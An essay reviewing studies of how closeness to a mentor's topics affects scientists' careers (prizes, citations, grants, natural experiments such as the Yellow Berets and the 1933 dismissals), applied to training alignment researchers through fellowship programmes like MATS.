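Here $E$ is the set of the student's papers, $R$ is the set of the mentor's, and $d(e, r)$ is the number of steps between a student's paper $e$ and a mentor's paper $r$.

Suppose Hanna and her mentor have two papers each. Someone cites her first paper together with his first, someone else cites his two papers together, and a third person cites her two together. Her first paper is then one step from his first and two from his second. Her second paper is two steps from his first and three from his second. The average distance between her papers and his is therefore two steps.

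In the text version, a language model turns each abstract into a long list of numbers, and papers on similar subjects get similar lists. Researchers can then compare papers' subjects without using citations.

Researchers who measure how far a student's work is from a mentor's must choose which of the mentor's papers to compare it with. Patsali, Pezzoni and Visentin (2024), in *Research independence*, studied 42,630 people who earned doctorates in science, engineering and mathematics in France between 2004 and 2013. They compared each thesis only with the supervisor's most similar paper. In one example, two students shared a supervisor who had written about the mechanics of inflatable tubes. One student's thesis, on how pressurised tubes buckle, had a distance of 0.058 from the supervisor's closest paper. The other's, which modelled the growth of sea life on boats and oil platforms, had a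 distance of 0.152.

How independent a student looks can depend a lot on whether we use her average distance from all her mentor's papers or her distance from the closest one. Suppose Hanna's mentor has written nine papers on probes and one on how well people spot lies, and she writes her thesis as a direct sequel to the tenth. If her thesis is 0.2 from each of the nine and 0.04 from the tenth, her average distance is 0.184, and she looks almost as independent as someone who ignored all ten papers. But her distance from the closest paper is only 0.04, so by that measure she has hardly moved away from her mentor's work.

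### Students of future prizewinners

Leaving a mentor's topics looks best when the outcome measured is prizes. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, followed 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics who published between 1960 and 2017. Strong students choose strong mentors, so simply comparing students would reveal little about what their mentors taught them. Ma and colleagues therefore matched mentors on 11 attributes, including field, citations, number of students and university rank, up to the year one of them won their first prize. Before that year, a student comparing the mentors' records would have had little reason to prefer the future winner.

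Among students who graduated before the prize, those of the future winner were 5.2 times as likely to win a prize as students of the matched mentors. In regressions that also controlled for factors such as the student's own citations, they were 2.1 times as likely to win a prize and 1.4 times as likely to enter the US National Academy of Sciences. The two groups got their first jobs at similarly ranked universities, so employers apparently saw them as equally promising.

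Ma and colleagues suggest that the future winners had a hidden skill and passed it on as tacit knowledge, which might include how to select problems. That would support what the laureates believed about their own teachers. However, the students might also have benefited from their mentor's fame after the prize. Ma and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with students who had graduated at least ten years before the mentor's prize, which gave them time to build their own reputations. The ratio was about the same, at 5.7. This makes the mentor's fame a less likely explanation, but a laureate can still nominate a student who left the laboratory twenty years ago.

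The most successful students tended to study different topics from their mentors, and students of future prizewinners were more likely to start their own research topics. If excellent mentors usually got their students to adopt their framing, I would expect those students to stay closer to their mentors' topics than other students do. The pattern seems more like Brodie, whose colleagues remembered him as a mentor who habitually moved on to new topics.

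The result about topics could also reflect how prize committees assign credit, rather than students choosing better problems. The regressions hold a student's citations constant, so they compare former students whose work attracted similar attention. Among these, a committee may prefer a student who works far from her mentor's topics because it can tell that the ideas were hers. Merton's laureates described the same difficulty with credit.

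### Writing papers with a former adviser

The more of a student's papers had the mentor as a coauthor, the less likely the student was to win a prize. Ma and colleagues report that the log odds of a prize fall by 1.5 as the share of joint papers goes from none to all. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and a fall of 1.5 in their logarithm multiplies them by $e^{-1.5}$, or about 0.22. For someone who would otherwise have a 2% chance of a prize,

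$$\frac{0.02}{0.98} \times e^{-1.5} \approx 0.00455,$$

which is a chance of about 0.45%. The coefficients in their regressions are larger, between −2.8 and −3.1. If these also describe the move from none to all, the 2% chance falls to about 0.1%.

Hardly anyone goes from writing none of their papers with their mentor to writing all of them together, though. If a scientist wrote 30% of her papers with her mentor instead of 10%, a 2% chance would fall to 1.5% using the figure in the paper's text, or to about 1.2% using the smaller of the coefficients.

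The share of a researcher's papers that were written with their adviser is also an awkward measure, because it depends on how many papers they write later. Suppose two chemists each write six papers with their adviser during the doctorate. One writes four more without the adviser and leaves research, so her share is 60%. The other writes 94 more without the adviser, so his share is 6%. The second chemist looks far more independent and is also much more likely to win a prize. Ma and colleagues adjust for each student's citations, which corrects some of this but probably not all.

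Rosenfeld and Maksimov (2022), in *Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?*, found a way to reduce this problem. Rosenfeld became curious about this when his head of department told him off for publishing with his former adviser after he got his own post. They first compared computer scientists by the share of their papers written with their adviser. Those who wrote 40–49% of their papers with their adviser scored 61–71% lower on three measures of citation success than those who wrote less than 10% with theirs.

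They then looked at the share year by year after graduation and used a clustering algorithm to sort similar careers into three groups. Some people stopped writing with their adviser almost at once, some tapered off over about five years, and a few continued. The table gives average citations and the average h-index, the largest number $h$ for which someone has $h$ papers with at least $h$ citations each.

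| | Stopped at once | Tapered off | Carried on |
|---|---|---|---|
| **At least 5 active years after graduation** | | | |
| Share of the 3,401 researchers | 57.3% | 34.0% | 8.7% |
| h-index | 24 | 22 | 20 |
| Citations | 2,311 | 1,924 | 1,622 |
| **At least 10 active years after graduation** | | | |
| Share of the 993 researchers | 60.3% | 36.7% | 3.0% |
| h-index | 38 | 36 | 32 |
| Citations | 4,520 | 3,682 | 2,541 |

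The people who stopped working on their mentor's topics at once did best on these measures. Their lead is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is much smaller than the simple share suggested. Among people with at least five active years, those who carried on had an h-index 17% lower and 30% fewer citations than those who stopped at once. The difference between tapering off and carrying on could easily be due to chance, and by ten years only 30 people were still carrying on.

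Rosenfeld and Maksimov also report that those who carried on had careers about 10% shorter, and they take this as a sign that independent researchers are more likely to survive in academia. But those who carried on had graduated about a year and a half later than the others. Because the data stop in 2020, that later start alone is enough to make a fifteen-year career look 10% shorter. It also leaves less time to collect citations.

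The people who carried on had advisers whose h-indexes were 9–10% higher than those of the other groups' advisers, so weaker advisers can't explain their weaker results. Perhaps a successful adviser has money, equipment and ideas that a young researcher finds hard to give up. Rosenfeld and Maksimov point out that continued collaboration could also raise the adviser's h-index, since former students who keep writing papers with him in effect enlarge his staff.

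Individual careers don't always fit the averages. Wade Trappe and Zhu Han had the same adviser. In the year after he graduated, Trappe wrote seven of his eight papers with that adviser. Three years later he wrote none with him, and he went on to become a leading researcher in cybersecurity. Han didn't publish a paper without the adviser until four years after graduating, and has written almost 50 with him. Han is among the most cited 1% of researchers in the world.

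### Staying close and winning grants

Judged by grants instead of prizes, staying close looks like the better choice. *Advisor–Advisee Research Overlap and Its Implications for Scientists’ Early-Career Performance*, by Ding, Liu and colleagues, followed 11,289 biomedical scientists who had trained in American laboratories between 1985 and 2009 and then started their own. It measured how much each scientist's research agenda overlapped with the adviser's, and how the scientist did in the first ten years of independence.

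People whose work overlapped more with their mentor's were more likely to win an R01, the National Institutes of Health's standard grant for an independent research project. They also won more of these grants and more money, published more and received more citations. Overlap showed no relationship with disruptiveness, which roughly measures whether later papers cite a work without also citing what it built on. People who stayed close therefore don't seem to have written less original papers, at least in their early work and as far as citations can show originality.

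Ding and colleagues considered two reasons why working on an adviser's topics might help a student. The student may absorb more of the adviser's tacit knowledge, or may benefit from the adviser's reputation. If reputation were the reason, students of famous advisers should benefit most. But in an earlier version of the paper, which covered 15,271 scientists, the benefit of overlap shrank as the adviser's status rose, so Ding and colleagues favour the tacit knowledge explanation.

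That fits the case for apprenticeship, but the skill may lie in making experiments work rather than in choosing them, as with Collins's lasers. A grant committee rewards both skills. A young scientist who proposes the next step in her adviser's programme can show early data, a working method and a record of using it, so the committee can be fairly sure she will finish. Hanna would look like a safe choice for the same reasons if she proposed a third project on probes, even if probes weren't worth another.

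The evidence is also weaker for citations than for funding. In the earlier version, Ding and colleagues called the evidence on scientific impact weak but found a consistent benefit for funding and the number of publications.

### Starting in a mentor's side topics

The largest of these comparisons covers more than 500,000 pairs of mentors and students in chemistry, neuroscience and physics over six decades. The researchers fitted a curve instead of a straight line and found that career citations rose with topic distance from the mentor up to a moderate distance, then fell. This held in all three fields and for both versions of topic distance described above, one based on text and the other on citations.

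Most former students in the top fifth by citations worked on some of their mentor's topics and some new ones. Few people in any group worked only on new topics, and the top fifth did so slightly less often than everyone else. The team also separated each mentor's main topics from the side topics. Students who ended up with more citations than their mentors tended to start in the side topics and then add topics of their own.

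In chemistry, 37% of former students earned more citations than their mentor in the mentor's side topics but fewer in the main ones, and only 1% did the reverse. This isn't a strong reason to avoid a mentor's main topic, because mentors earn most of their citations there and so are much easier to overtake elsewhere. A student who earns more citations than a probe specialist on a question the specialist worked on only twice hasn't necessarily chosen a better question.

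More importantly, a side topic still belongs to the mentor. Hanna's mentor has one paper on how well people spot lies, and she could extend it with his help, his contacts and his opinion of what would count as a good result. Her topic would be a moderate distance from his main work, but she would still be extending his agenda. So the peak at moderate distance is no argument against starting on a mentor's problem, and it may be a reason to ask the mentor which problems he has no time for.

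### How much of the conflict is real

| | Closeness to the mentor | Success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Topics and share of joint papers | Prizes and honours over a career | Distance better on both |
| Rosenfeld and Maksimov | Joint papers each year | Citations | Stopping at once better |
| Ding and colleagues | Topics | Grants, papers and citations in the first ten years | Closeness better |
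| Half a million pairs | Topics and joint papers | Citations over a career | Moderate distance best |

Two of these results are compatible, because Rosenfeld and Maksimov counted joint papers while Ding and colleagues compared topics, and a person can leave an adviser but stay on the topic. Krebs did something similar when he left Warburg and kept using his methods. Conversely, the French student who wrote about pressurised tubes co-wrote a paper with their supervisor that had little in common with the thesis. Patsali and colleagues use the case to show that writing together doesn't make two people's topics the same.

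The team that studied half a million pairs found something similar among scientists with careers of at least 30 years. In chemistry and neuroscience, people who kept writing with their mentor after the first five years ended up with fewer citations, and in physics, so did people who wrote a lot with their mentor early on. But in all three fields, people who shared more collaborators with their mentor had more citations. Hanna might do well to keep working with the people she met through her mentor, even if she stops writing papers with him.

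The real disagreement is over whether to stay close to a mentor's topics. Ding and colleagues found that closeness helps, while Ma and colleagues found that distance does. The simplest explanation is that they looked at different stages of a career, since staying can look better at first and leaving later, as in the earlier example of Hanna's grant renewal.

Some evidence supports this. In the half-million pairs, former students earned about as many citations from their mentor's main topics as from the side topics in their first ten years. After that, they earned more from the side topics, and after about twenty years they also earned more from new topics of their own than from the main ones. Ma and colleagues also found a reversal after about ten years. Students of future prizewinners at first had weaker records than students of the matched mentors, averaging 28 citations a year against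 37, but later had stronger ones. That comparison is between kinds of mentor, not between near and distant topics, but it shows that a ten-year window, like the one Ding and colleagues used, can favor the group that later falls behind.

The disagreement could also arise if success rises with distance from a mentor's topics up to a point and then falls. Suppose success at distance $d$ is $25 - (d - 5)^2$, which peaks at a distance of 5. People at distances 1 to 4 score 9, 16, 21 and 24, so a straight line fitted to their scores rises by 5 points per step. People at distances 6 to 9 score 24, 21, 16 and 9, so a line fitted to their scores falls by 5 points per step. With people spread evenly from 1 to 9, the line is flat and distance seems not to matter. Ma and colleagues could have studied people on one side of such a peak and Ding and colleagues people on the other.

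This is neat, but I am less convinced by it. Nobody has put the two samples on the same scale, and it seems odd that biomedical scientists who had just left an adviser's laboratory would mostly have moved too far from the adviser's topics. The French data don't suggest a peak either. Patsali and colleagues sorted theses into quarters by distance from the supervisor's work. Students in each of the three more distant quarters were over 3 percentage points more likely to start an academic career than those in the closest quarter. That looks more like a penalty for staying very close than a reward for any particular distance.

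Results also differ by field. Among the French graduates who stayed in academia, greater distance went with better outcomes in mathematics and physics and worse ones in engineering and in medicine, biology and chemistry. The worse outcomes in medicine and biology fit the findings of Ding and colleagues, who studied only biomedical scientists. An experimental biologist who leaves her adviser's topic may also leave behind cell lines, equipment and years of practice, while a mathematician loses much less. But biomedicine and chemistry were two of the four fields that Ma and colleagues studied, and the curve from the half-million pairs looked similar in chemistry and physics. Differences between fields therefore probably explain only part of the disagreement between the studies.

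The mentor's fame is a less obvious possible explanation. Ma and colleagues studied future prizewinners and mentors with equally strong records, and Ding and colleagues found that overlap helps least when the adviser has high status. A student who continues a famous scientist's work may get little credit for it, while a student who continues a lesser-known scientist's work may simply look competent. If so, the students with the most reason to leave their mentor's topics may unfortunately also be the most tempted to stay, since the computer scientists who carried on with their advisers had the strongest ones.

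For alignment, time and the mentor's fame seem the most useful explanations. Funders often decide within months, which favours people who stay close to their mentor's topics. The best-known mentors run the most sought-after streams, and their fellows will find it hardest to show which ideas were their own.

### Having two mentors

In the earlier error model, a second mentor helped Hanna a lot if the two mentors' errors were independent, but hardly at all if they were correlated. Biologists' careers allow a rough test of this, because many biologists train with one mentor for the doctorate and another as a postdoc.

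Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, studied 18,856 people, mostly in neuroscience, who had done both graduate and postdoctoral training. They counted people as continuing in research if they later trained at least one graduate student or postdoctoral researcher. 60% of the sample never did. They compared the words in abstracts that each trainee and both mentors had published by the end of the training, leaving out joint papers.

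Trainees were more likely to continue if their two mentors worked on different things, and also if their own work resembled each mentor's. Liénard and colleagues conclude that the successful trainees combined two kinds of expertise. Someone who trains with a specialist in hearing and then a specialist in statistics, and uses both fields, can ask questions that neither mentor would have asked alone.

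So a trainee's work can stay close to a mentor's while still differing from it. Work that lies between two mentors' topics is at a moderate distance from each, which might partly explain why trainees at a moderate distance do well in the half-million pairs, though neither team tested this.

Mentors with a recent academic ancestor in common also tended to publish on more similar topics, which fits the error model's assumption that mentors from the same group have correlated errors. Trainees whose mentors were fewer than four steps apart in the academic family tree were less likely to continue in research, but this may reflect the similarity of their mentors' papers rather than a separate effect of ancestry.

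The difference between the mentors' work had a fairly minor influence. In the model Liénard and colleagues built to predict trainees' careers, the number of people each mentor had trained contributed about eight times as much to the fit as the similarity of the mentors' work. One more trainee per decade for the postdoctoral mentor was associated with 8.9% higher odds that the trainee would continue. When they combined all the variables, they kept the trainee's closeness to the postdoctoral mentor and dropped closeness to the graduate mentor, which didn't improve the predictions. The idea of combining two kinds of expertise therefore rests partly on a pattern that held for only one of the two mentors.

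They did not observe anyone combining ideas, either. Trainees with two unlike mentors also have two sets of contacts, so people in more departments can recommend them. That would help them get a post even if they had learned nothing about choosing problems.

Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, studied 95,502 scientists, mainly mathematicians, who got their doctorates after 1945 and before 2000. They measured success by how many doctoral students each scientist went on to supervise. Scientists with two or more doctoral supervisors did better on average than those with one. Those whose supervisors came from different areas were more likely to supervise many students, but also more likely to supervise none.

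Wuestman and colleagues call diverse supervision a "high-risk, high-gain strategy". A student may spend years trying to combine two sets of methods that don't fit together, or may combine them and find that neither community wants the result. The error model left out this risk because it treated each mentor's opinion as a reading on the same scale, which Hanna could average. If one mentor thinks the way to catch a deceptive model is to read its activations, and the other thinks researchers first need a theory of what deception is, there may be no project halfway between them.

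A second mentor may still be good for alignment as a whole. Suppose that of ten newcomers with dissimilar mentors, seven get nowhere and one finds an approach nobody else had considered. That might be a welcome result for the field when researchers don't know which agendas will work, but Hanna has only one career and might not accept those odds.

### Who leaves, and who disappears from the records

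Ability may explain both why some students leave their mentors and why they succeed. A university that thinks someone brilliant gives her a post, money and students of her own, so she has less time to write papers with her old adviser, but she would have done well in any case. Among the computer scientists, those who left and those who stayed already differed during their doctorates. Those who stopped writing with their adviser immediately afterwards had written 49% of their doctoral papers with the adviser, compared with 69% for those who carried on.

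Rosenfeld and Maksimov partly address this. The two groups had published about the same number of papers during the doctorate, 4.08 and 3.95 on average, so it is less likely that one group worked harder or faster. But paper counts are a poor measure of who had better ideas. To address this properly, researchers need to study events that separate people from their mentors regardless of ability, such as a mentor's sudden death.

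Another problem is that the comparison leaves out most scientists who quit. Rosenfeld and Maksimov required at least five active years after graduation, Ding and colleagues included only people who had become faculty, and the team that studied half a million pairs required 30-year careers for some of its results. These requirements exclude many people, since 41% of the postdoctoral researchers in a dataset of more than 45,000 careers left academia, according to The Scientist's *Postdocs Who Publish Hit Papers Are More Likely to Stay and Succeed*.

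Suppose 100 students stay on their mentor's topics, and all of them have decent careers that score 4 points. Another 100 leave their mentor's topics. Of these, 20 do brilliantly and score 10, while 80 quit science and score 1. Those who left average 2.8, so staying was better on average. But a researcher who sees only the people still in science would compare 10 with 4 and advise everyone to leave their mentor's topics.

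It isn't clear that scientists who leave their mentor's topics quit research more often. The French graduates with more independent theses were slightly more likely to start an academic career, by about one percentage point for each standard deviation of distance from their mentor's work. But Liénard and colleagues found that trainees whose work resembled their mentors' were more likely to continue. Records that omit scientists who quit could therefore make leaving look better than it is in one field and worse in another.

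None of these teams measured taste. Citations, grants and having doctoral students of one's own all depend partly on taste, but also on skill, luck, contacts and fashion. Ma and colleagues come closest because they looked at prizes, which usually go to work that people still think is important years later, but prizes also depend on who gets the credit and on patronage.

None of these studies looked at alignment researchers, and a similar study of them would be hard to do. In the half-million pairs, new topics overtake a mentor's main ones about twenty years after the researcher leaves, and the alignment field is too young to have many people who left a mentor that long ago. MATS could still measure how far its former fellows have moved from their mentors' topics after one, three and five years. This would be cheap, and nobody seems to know the answer.

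Even then, topic distance could mislead, because it doesn't measure whether a researcher still accepts her mentor's framing. Suppose Hanna is considering two projects after she leaves her mentor. In one, she would stop studying activations and look for signs of deception in models' written reasoning. Her methods and citations would change, so she would appear to have moved far from her mentor's work, but she would still be assuming that deception is the main danger. In the other, she would use her old probes to test whether models deceive anyone without being trained or prompted to. Her abstract would read much like her mentor's, so she would appear to have stayed close to his work, although a negative result might persuade her that he had been working on the wrong problem.

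## Natural experiments on losing or gaining a mentor

In a natural experiment, an outside event such as a war or a death changes who trains with whom. Because the students didn't cause the change, differences in how they do afterwards are less likely to arise from good students picking good mentors.

Suppose Hanna's mentor had fallen ill a week before she started, and MATS had moved her to a stream on biosecurity. If she still worked on biosecurity ten years later, her earlier interests would be a poor explanation.

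### Doctors who wanted to avoid Vietnam

During the Vietnam War the United States drafted doctors, but they could serve by joining a training programme at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency. Young doctors in the programme did research under NIH scientists on its Maryland campus, usually for two years. About a fifth of eligible medical graduates applied in 1963 and close to four fifths by 1971, though the 1971 figure rests on anecdote. Many applicants would not otherwise have considered research. Anthony Fauci, who later ran the NIH's institute for infectious diseases, said he went there "because I didn't have any choice". The trainees came to call themselves the Yellow Berets, a joke about draft dodgers and the army's Green Berets.

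*Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2020) traced the careers of 3,075 men who applied between 1965 and 1975 and reached the interview stage. Of these, 1,929 attended and 1,146 did not.

The comparison is imperfect because no record survives of who only just missed a place, and the men who got in had stronger credentials. For example, 38% of them belonged to a medical honour society, compared with 26% of the others. Azoulay and colleagues therefore weighted the two groups to match on medical school, early publications and other things known at the time. They also looked at the draft lottery, which would have created random differences in who attended if it had pushed some men into the programme, but men whose numbers came up were no more likely to attend.

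After the weighting, attendees were 17 percentage points more likely to start out in a research job, and they published 60–68% more papers over their careers. Interviewers might still have spotted promise that the records don't show, but the effect was at least as large among applicants who had published nothing, and interviewers had little evidence to judge them by. Some choices also seem to have been fairly arbitrary. Harold Varmus, who later shared a Nobel Prize, thought he got his place because he had studied literature and his interviewer's wife, a poet, complained that her husband's colleagues seldom talked about books.

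These results show that two or three years of training can lead to a research career, but the kind of research the men went on to do is more relevant to entrenchment. Azoulay and colleagues sorted the men's papers by subject keywords. Papers that used laboratory methods counted as translational if they were about a disease and as basic science if they weren't. The table gives the weighted difference in output between attendees and non-attendees, among men who published.

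| Kind of paper | During training | Rest of career |
|---|---|---|
| Basic science | +156% | +115% |
| Translational | +67% | +53% |
| Clinical trials | +65% | +54% |
| Other clinical research | −10% | +15% |

The differences in the last row could easily be due to chance. In the other rows, most of the gap that opened during training persisted over the following decades. The NIH's leaders had arranged the campus to bring laboratory and clinic together, and the trainees seem to have kept working that way after they left.

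We can't tell from these figures whether each man kept his own mentor's style. They compare attendees with non-attendees, so a trainee who rejected everything his own mentor did but copied the laboratory next door would still count towards the gap.

Azoulay and colleagues doubt that interviewers could have picked people for their aptitude for translational research. That seems right, but an applicant who liked laboratory work could have said so in the interview, and his later papers would then partly reflect a taste he already had. Former trainees also went on to staff many American medical schools, so a man who kept working in the NIH style often had colleagues who worked the same way. Some of what looks like a habit may therefore have been a sensible response to his new department.

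Christian Anfinsen, an NIH scientist who later won a Nobel Prize, wrote in 1963 that trainees should work on problems of their own choice and not be "servants" in their supervisor's research. If the laboratories followed his advice, many trainees picked up the institution's style without extending anyone's agenda. Hanna might also choose all her own questions and still learn from the people around her what a question should look like. But Anfinsen was describing an ideal, and the career data don't record who chose each trainee's problem.

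The data also bear on how long an apprenticeship should last. Men who stayed for two years published 49% more than non-attendees, and men who stayed for three or more published 106% more. The benefit of extra time levels off in the toy model of apprenticeship length, but not in these figures. However, after two years a supervisor knows who is good and can encourage them to stay, so the third year may have helped much less than it appears to.

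The programme's effect on publications shrank for the last applicants. Among those who applied from 1973 to 1975, attendees published about 15% more than non-attendees, a difference that could be due to chance. Azoulay and colleagues think that by then other places had begun to offer good research training. If so, the men needed good mentors but could find them outside Maryland.

### Mathematicians who lost their professors

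In April 1933 the new Nazi government passed a law to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the German civil service, which included most university professors. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) used the dismissals to study what happened to doctoral students in mathematics. German universities lost 18.3% of their mathematics professors within two years, including Richard Courant and John von Neumann. Göttingen, one of the best departments, lost more than half its staff, while some departments lost no one because they had employed nobody the Nazis wanted to remove.

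Waldinger compared students in the departments that lost professors with students in those that didn't, using records of everyone who earned a mathematics doctorate at a German university between 1923 and 1938. He measured a department's quality by how often other mathematicians cited its professors. A one-standard-deviation rise in quality made a student 13 percentage points more likely to publish the dissertation in a top journal and 10 points more likely to become a full professor. It also added 6.3 lifetime citations; the average student received about 11.

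Mathematicians need little equipment, so losing a well-stocked laboratory can't explain much of this. But the students lost introductions and references as well as teaching. Most of the dismissed professors emigrated almost at once, which made it extremely difficult to keep supervising anyone informally.

Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010) reports that students of highly cited professors suffered most from the dismissals. This counts against the view that eminent mentors mainly pass on their blind spots, because students who lost such a mentor early should then have done better.

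However, Waldinger's students didn't become independent when their professors left. They presumably finished under whoever remained, so his results mostly compare strong departments with weaker ones. The results suggest that Hanna would do worse with a poor mentor than with a good one, which hardly anyone disputes, but they don't show how she would do if she had to choose her own problems halfway through.

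A study that addressed this would follow students who lost an adviser midway and compare them with classmates in the same research group whose advisers stayed. It would record who finished, who took over the supervision, and what each student worked on five years later. If people outside the group judged that the students who lost their advisers chose worse problems, that would support apprenticeship, while better problems would support the worry about entrenchment.

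Established scientists seem to depend much less on their local colleagues. *Peer Effects in Science*, which also uses the Nazi dismissals, found that the quality of professors' local colleagues did not affect how much they produced, although the quality of their coauthors did. It attributes the contrast with young researchers to professional networks, which young researchers don't yet have outside their own university. Hanna's reliance on her mentor should therefore ease as she gets to know people elsewhere. But the finding is about productivity, and she could stop needing his help long before she questioned his views.

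### What happens to a field when its leader dies

A leader's death can also show how far one person controls what a field works on. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at an average age of 61. For each paper a scientist had published as head of a laboratory in their last five years, they collected the papers that PubMed, an index of biomedical research, lists as closely related. They treated each collection as a small subfield, and compared the resulting 3,076 subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose leaders were still alive.

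They left out the dead scientists' own papers. Among the rest, papers by people who had ever published with the dead scientist fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%, and the rise kept growing for years. Former collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers before the deaths, so total output changed little.

Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but drew on newer ideas and mostly cited work from outside it. The number of their papers among the most cited 1% of biomedical research rose by 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter did not rise.

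The dead scientists probably hadn't kept rivals out by turning down their grants and papers, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on an NIH grant panel and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders didn't want to challenge a dominant figure. Newcomers' output rose by 13% after the death of a more highly cited scientist, but by only 4% after the death of a less cited one, a rise that could be chance. The dead scientist's collaborators may also have continued to discourage outsiders. Where many of them had sat on grant panels, there was no sign of a rise in newcomers' papers.

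This supports a field-level version of the entrenchment claim. Researchers in a subfield can overlook useful ideas that people elsewhere already have, for years, while the subfield's leader is alive. Hanna's understanding of probes could have similar gaps. If her mentor is the best-known person in the area, the researchers most likely to find fault with his approach may work on something else, and she would rarely hear their objections.

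The results are much weaker evidence about how the death affected the thinking of the people he trained. The collaborators include anyone who had coauthored a paper with him, so some were former students and others were colleagues his own age. They might have published less in the subfield because they were free to follow other interests. An earlier study that Azoulay and colleagues describe makes this less likely, at least as the whole explanation. It found that the coauthors of eminent scientists who died published less overall, especially if their own separate work had been on similar topics. They seem to have lost someone they needed, which could have happened even if they still shared all his beliefs.

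The deaths of younger scientists accounted for most of the change, and the effect for older scientists was small and uncertain. Age and stubbornness are therefore probably not the main reason outsiders stayed away. The study's title alludes to Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die, which would suggest the largest effects when the oldest scientists died.

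Science as a whole may not have gained either. The newcomers didn't publish more in total, so their new papers replaced work they would have done in other areas. Azoulay and colleagues also point out that a leader who keeps a young field to a shared set of assumptions may help it make steady progress. That argument would apply to alignment, which is a young field, as long as the leader's assumptions were roughly right.

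### Habits that played no part in the choice

Hanna chose her mentor because she wanted to work on lie detection. If she still cares about lie detection in ten years, that may be due as much to the interest she started with as to his influence. But when she applied, she knew nothing about many of his other views, such as whether he thinks safety researchers should work inside AI companies. If she later shares those views, it is harder to say that she picked him for them.

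Liu, Stuart and Azoulay (2017), in *Social Influence Given (Partially) Deliberate Matching*, applied this reasoning to postdoctoral researchers and their advisers. People choose each other for a few features that matter to the work, and are then exposed to each other's other features too. A young biologist might join a laboratory for its research on cell division, for example, and only later learn that its head has founded two companies. Liu and colleagues found that postdocs took up their advisers' commercial habits even though they hadn't chosen the advisers for them. Because no outside event matched postdocs with advisers, the argument depends on showing that commercial habits played no part in the choice, and a postdoc who hoped to make money might have asked about them beforehand.

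An experiment with students in an entrepreneurship class avoids that problem. Eesley and Wang, in *Social Influence in Career Choice*, report that the students were randomly assigned either an entrepreneur or someone else as a mentor. Those who got an entrepreneur were more likely to go into entrepreneurial careers, particularly if their parents weren't entrepreneurs. A class is very different from a research apprenticeship. Still, it makes sense that a mentor has most influence on someone who has seen little of the alternatives, such as a physics graduate who is new to alignment.

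Fellowship programmes could use the same idea. Before a round starts, they could ask mentors and fellows about matters the stream descriptions don't mention, such as how soon advanced AI will arrive or whether governments should slow it down. They could ask the fellows again two years later. If Hanna and the fellows in other streams had each moved towards their own mentor's answers, the mentors would probably have caused some of the change. The method works badly for the mentor's central framing, because the stream description advertises it and people apply with it in mind.

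### When a lasting habit stops paying

All this makes it plausible that newcomers pick up long-lasting habits from the people who train them. Both sides of the argument about apprenticeship expect that. They disagree about whether the habits are good, and measuring how long habits last can't settle that. At forty, Hanna might still compare every new method with simply asking the model whether it lied, which is an excellent habit, but she might also still start every project with the activations because she never thinks of starting anywhere else.

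We would learn more from seeing what Hanna did once a habit like this stopped being useful. Suppose that in 2032 developers switch to models that probes can't read. Some people working on probes will have learned from a mentor like Hanna's, and others will have taken them up on their own. If the mentor's former fellows keep trying to rescue probes for years after equally skilled colleagues have moved on, he made it harder for them to see when probes had stopped working. If they notice the problem as early as anyone and leave, he taught them to recognize when a method no longer works, which is more useful than knowing how to use probes.

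Researchers could already run a version of this test on the records of the Yellow Berets, because the records cover whole careers and tag papers by laboratory method. They could pick methods that later fell out of use and check whether men who learned them at the NIH gave them up before or after men who learned them elsewhere.

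## Interviews with those who hire and train alignment researchers

Alignment is too young for long career records, so the nearest substitute is what employers and mentors say about the newcomers they have worked with. MATS has collected such opinions twice. In winter and spring 2024, its staff held 31 interviews of half an hour to two hours with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed another 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders.

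### Iterators, connectors and amplifiers

The 2024 interviewers sorted researchers into three types. Iterators are strong experimenters who quickly advance existing agendas. Connectors link theory with experiments and start new agendas. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most useful managing people and projects or explaining the work to others. Few people fit one type exactly. The interviewers counted Nanda and Olah as iterators, so an iterator can evidently have strong views about which problems matter.

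| Employer or setting in 2024 | Most wanted | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at the largest AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Few employers wanted connectors, because a small organisation usually forms around one founder's ideas and then needs people to pursue them. A reader objected that asking existing organisations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Employers would presumably give the same answers even if every agenda in the field were mistaken.

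The interviewers' account of how iterators develop closely matches the case for apprenticeship. An iterator may start working on something only because she has heard it is useful, then become more discerning and ambitious as she runs many experiments and takes part in the field's arguments. Connectors need to read widely and regularly debate people who will test their ideas, partly because they are more prone to anchoring on a theory. MATS decided to favour iterators when choosing fellows, partly because it believed that with enough experience they often do well in connectors' roles too. It didn't say how many had moved into those roles.

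Some employers who wanted a manager with strong taste had noticed that people with taste and vision seemed less willing to compromise. They chose the better collaborator, since existing leaders could supply the taste. If Hanna acquired independent judgment, it might count slightly against her for such a job.

### What employers wanted by late 2025

Iterators were still in demand in the later interviews, but most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the daily experimental work. MATS told a reader that the large AI companies now want something closer to a mix of the two types, or at least iterators with extreme research taste. These forecasts deserve some caution, because nobody had formally checked how well the 2024 answers held up, and the people interviewed that year had disagreed about future needs.

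MATS calls research taste perhaps the most essential skill to develop and the most elusive. Employers can rarely teach it because they have too few senior people to supervise beginners. They hire people who already need little supervision, mainly those they or a trusted colleague have worked with. Fellowships therefore have to provide much of the early training.

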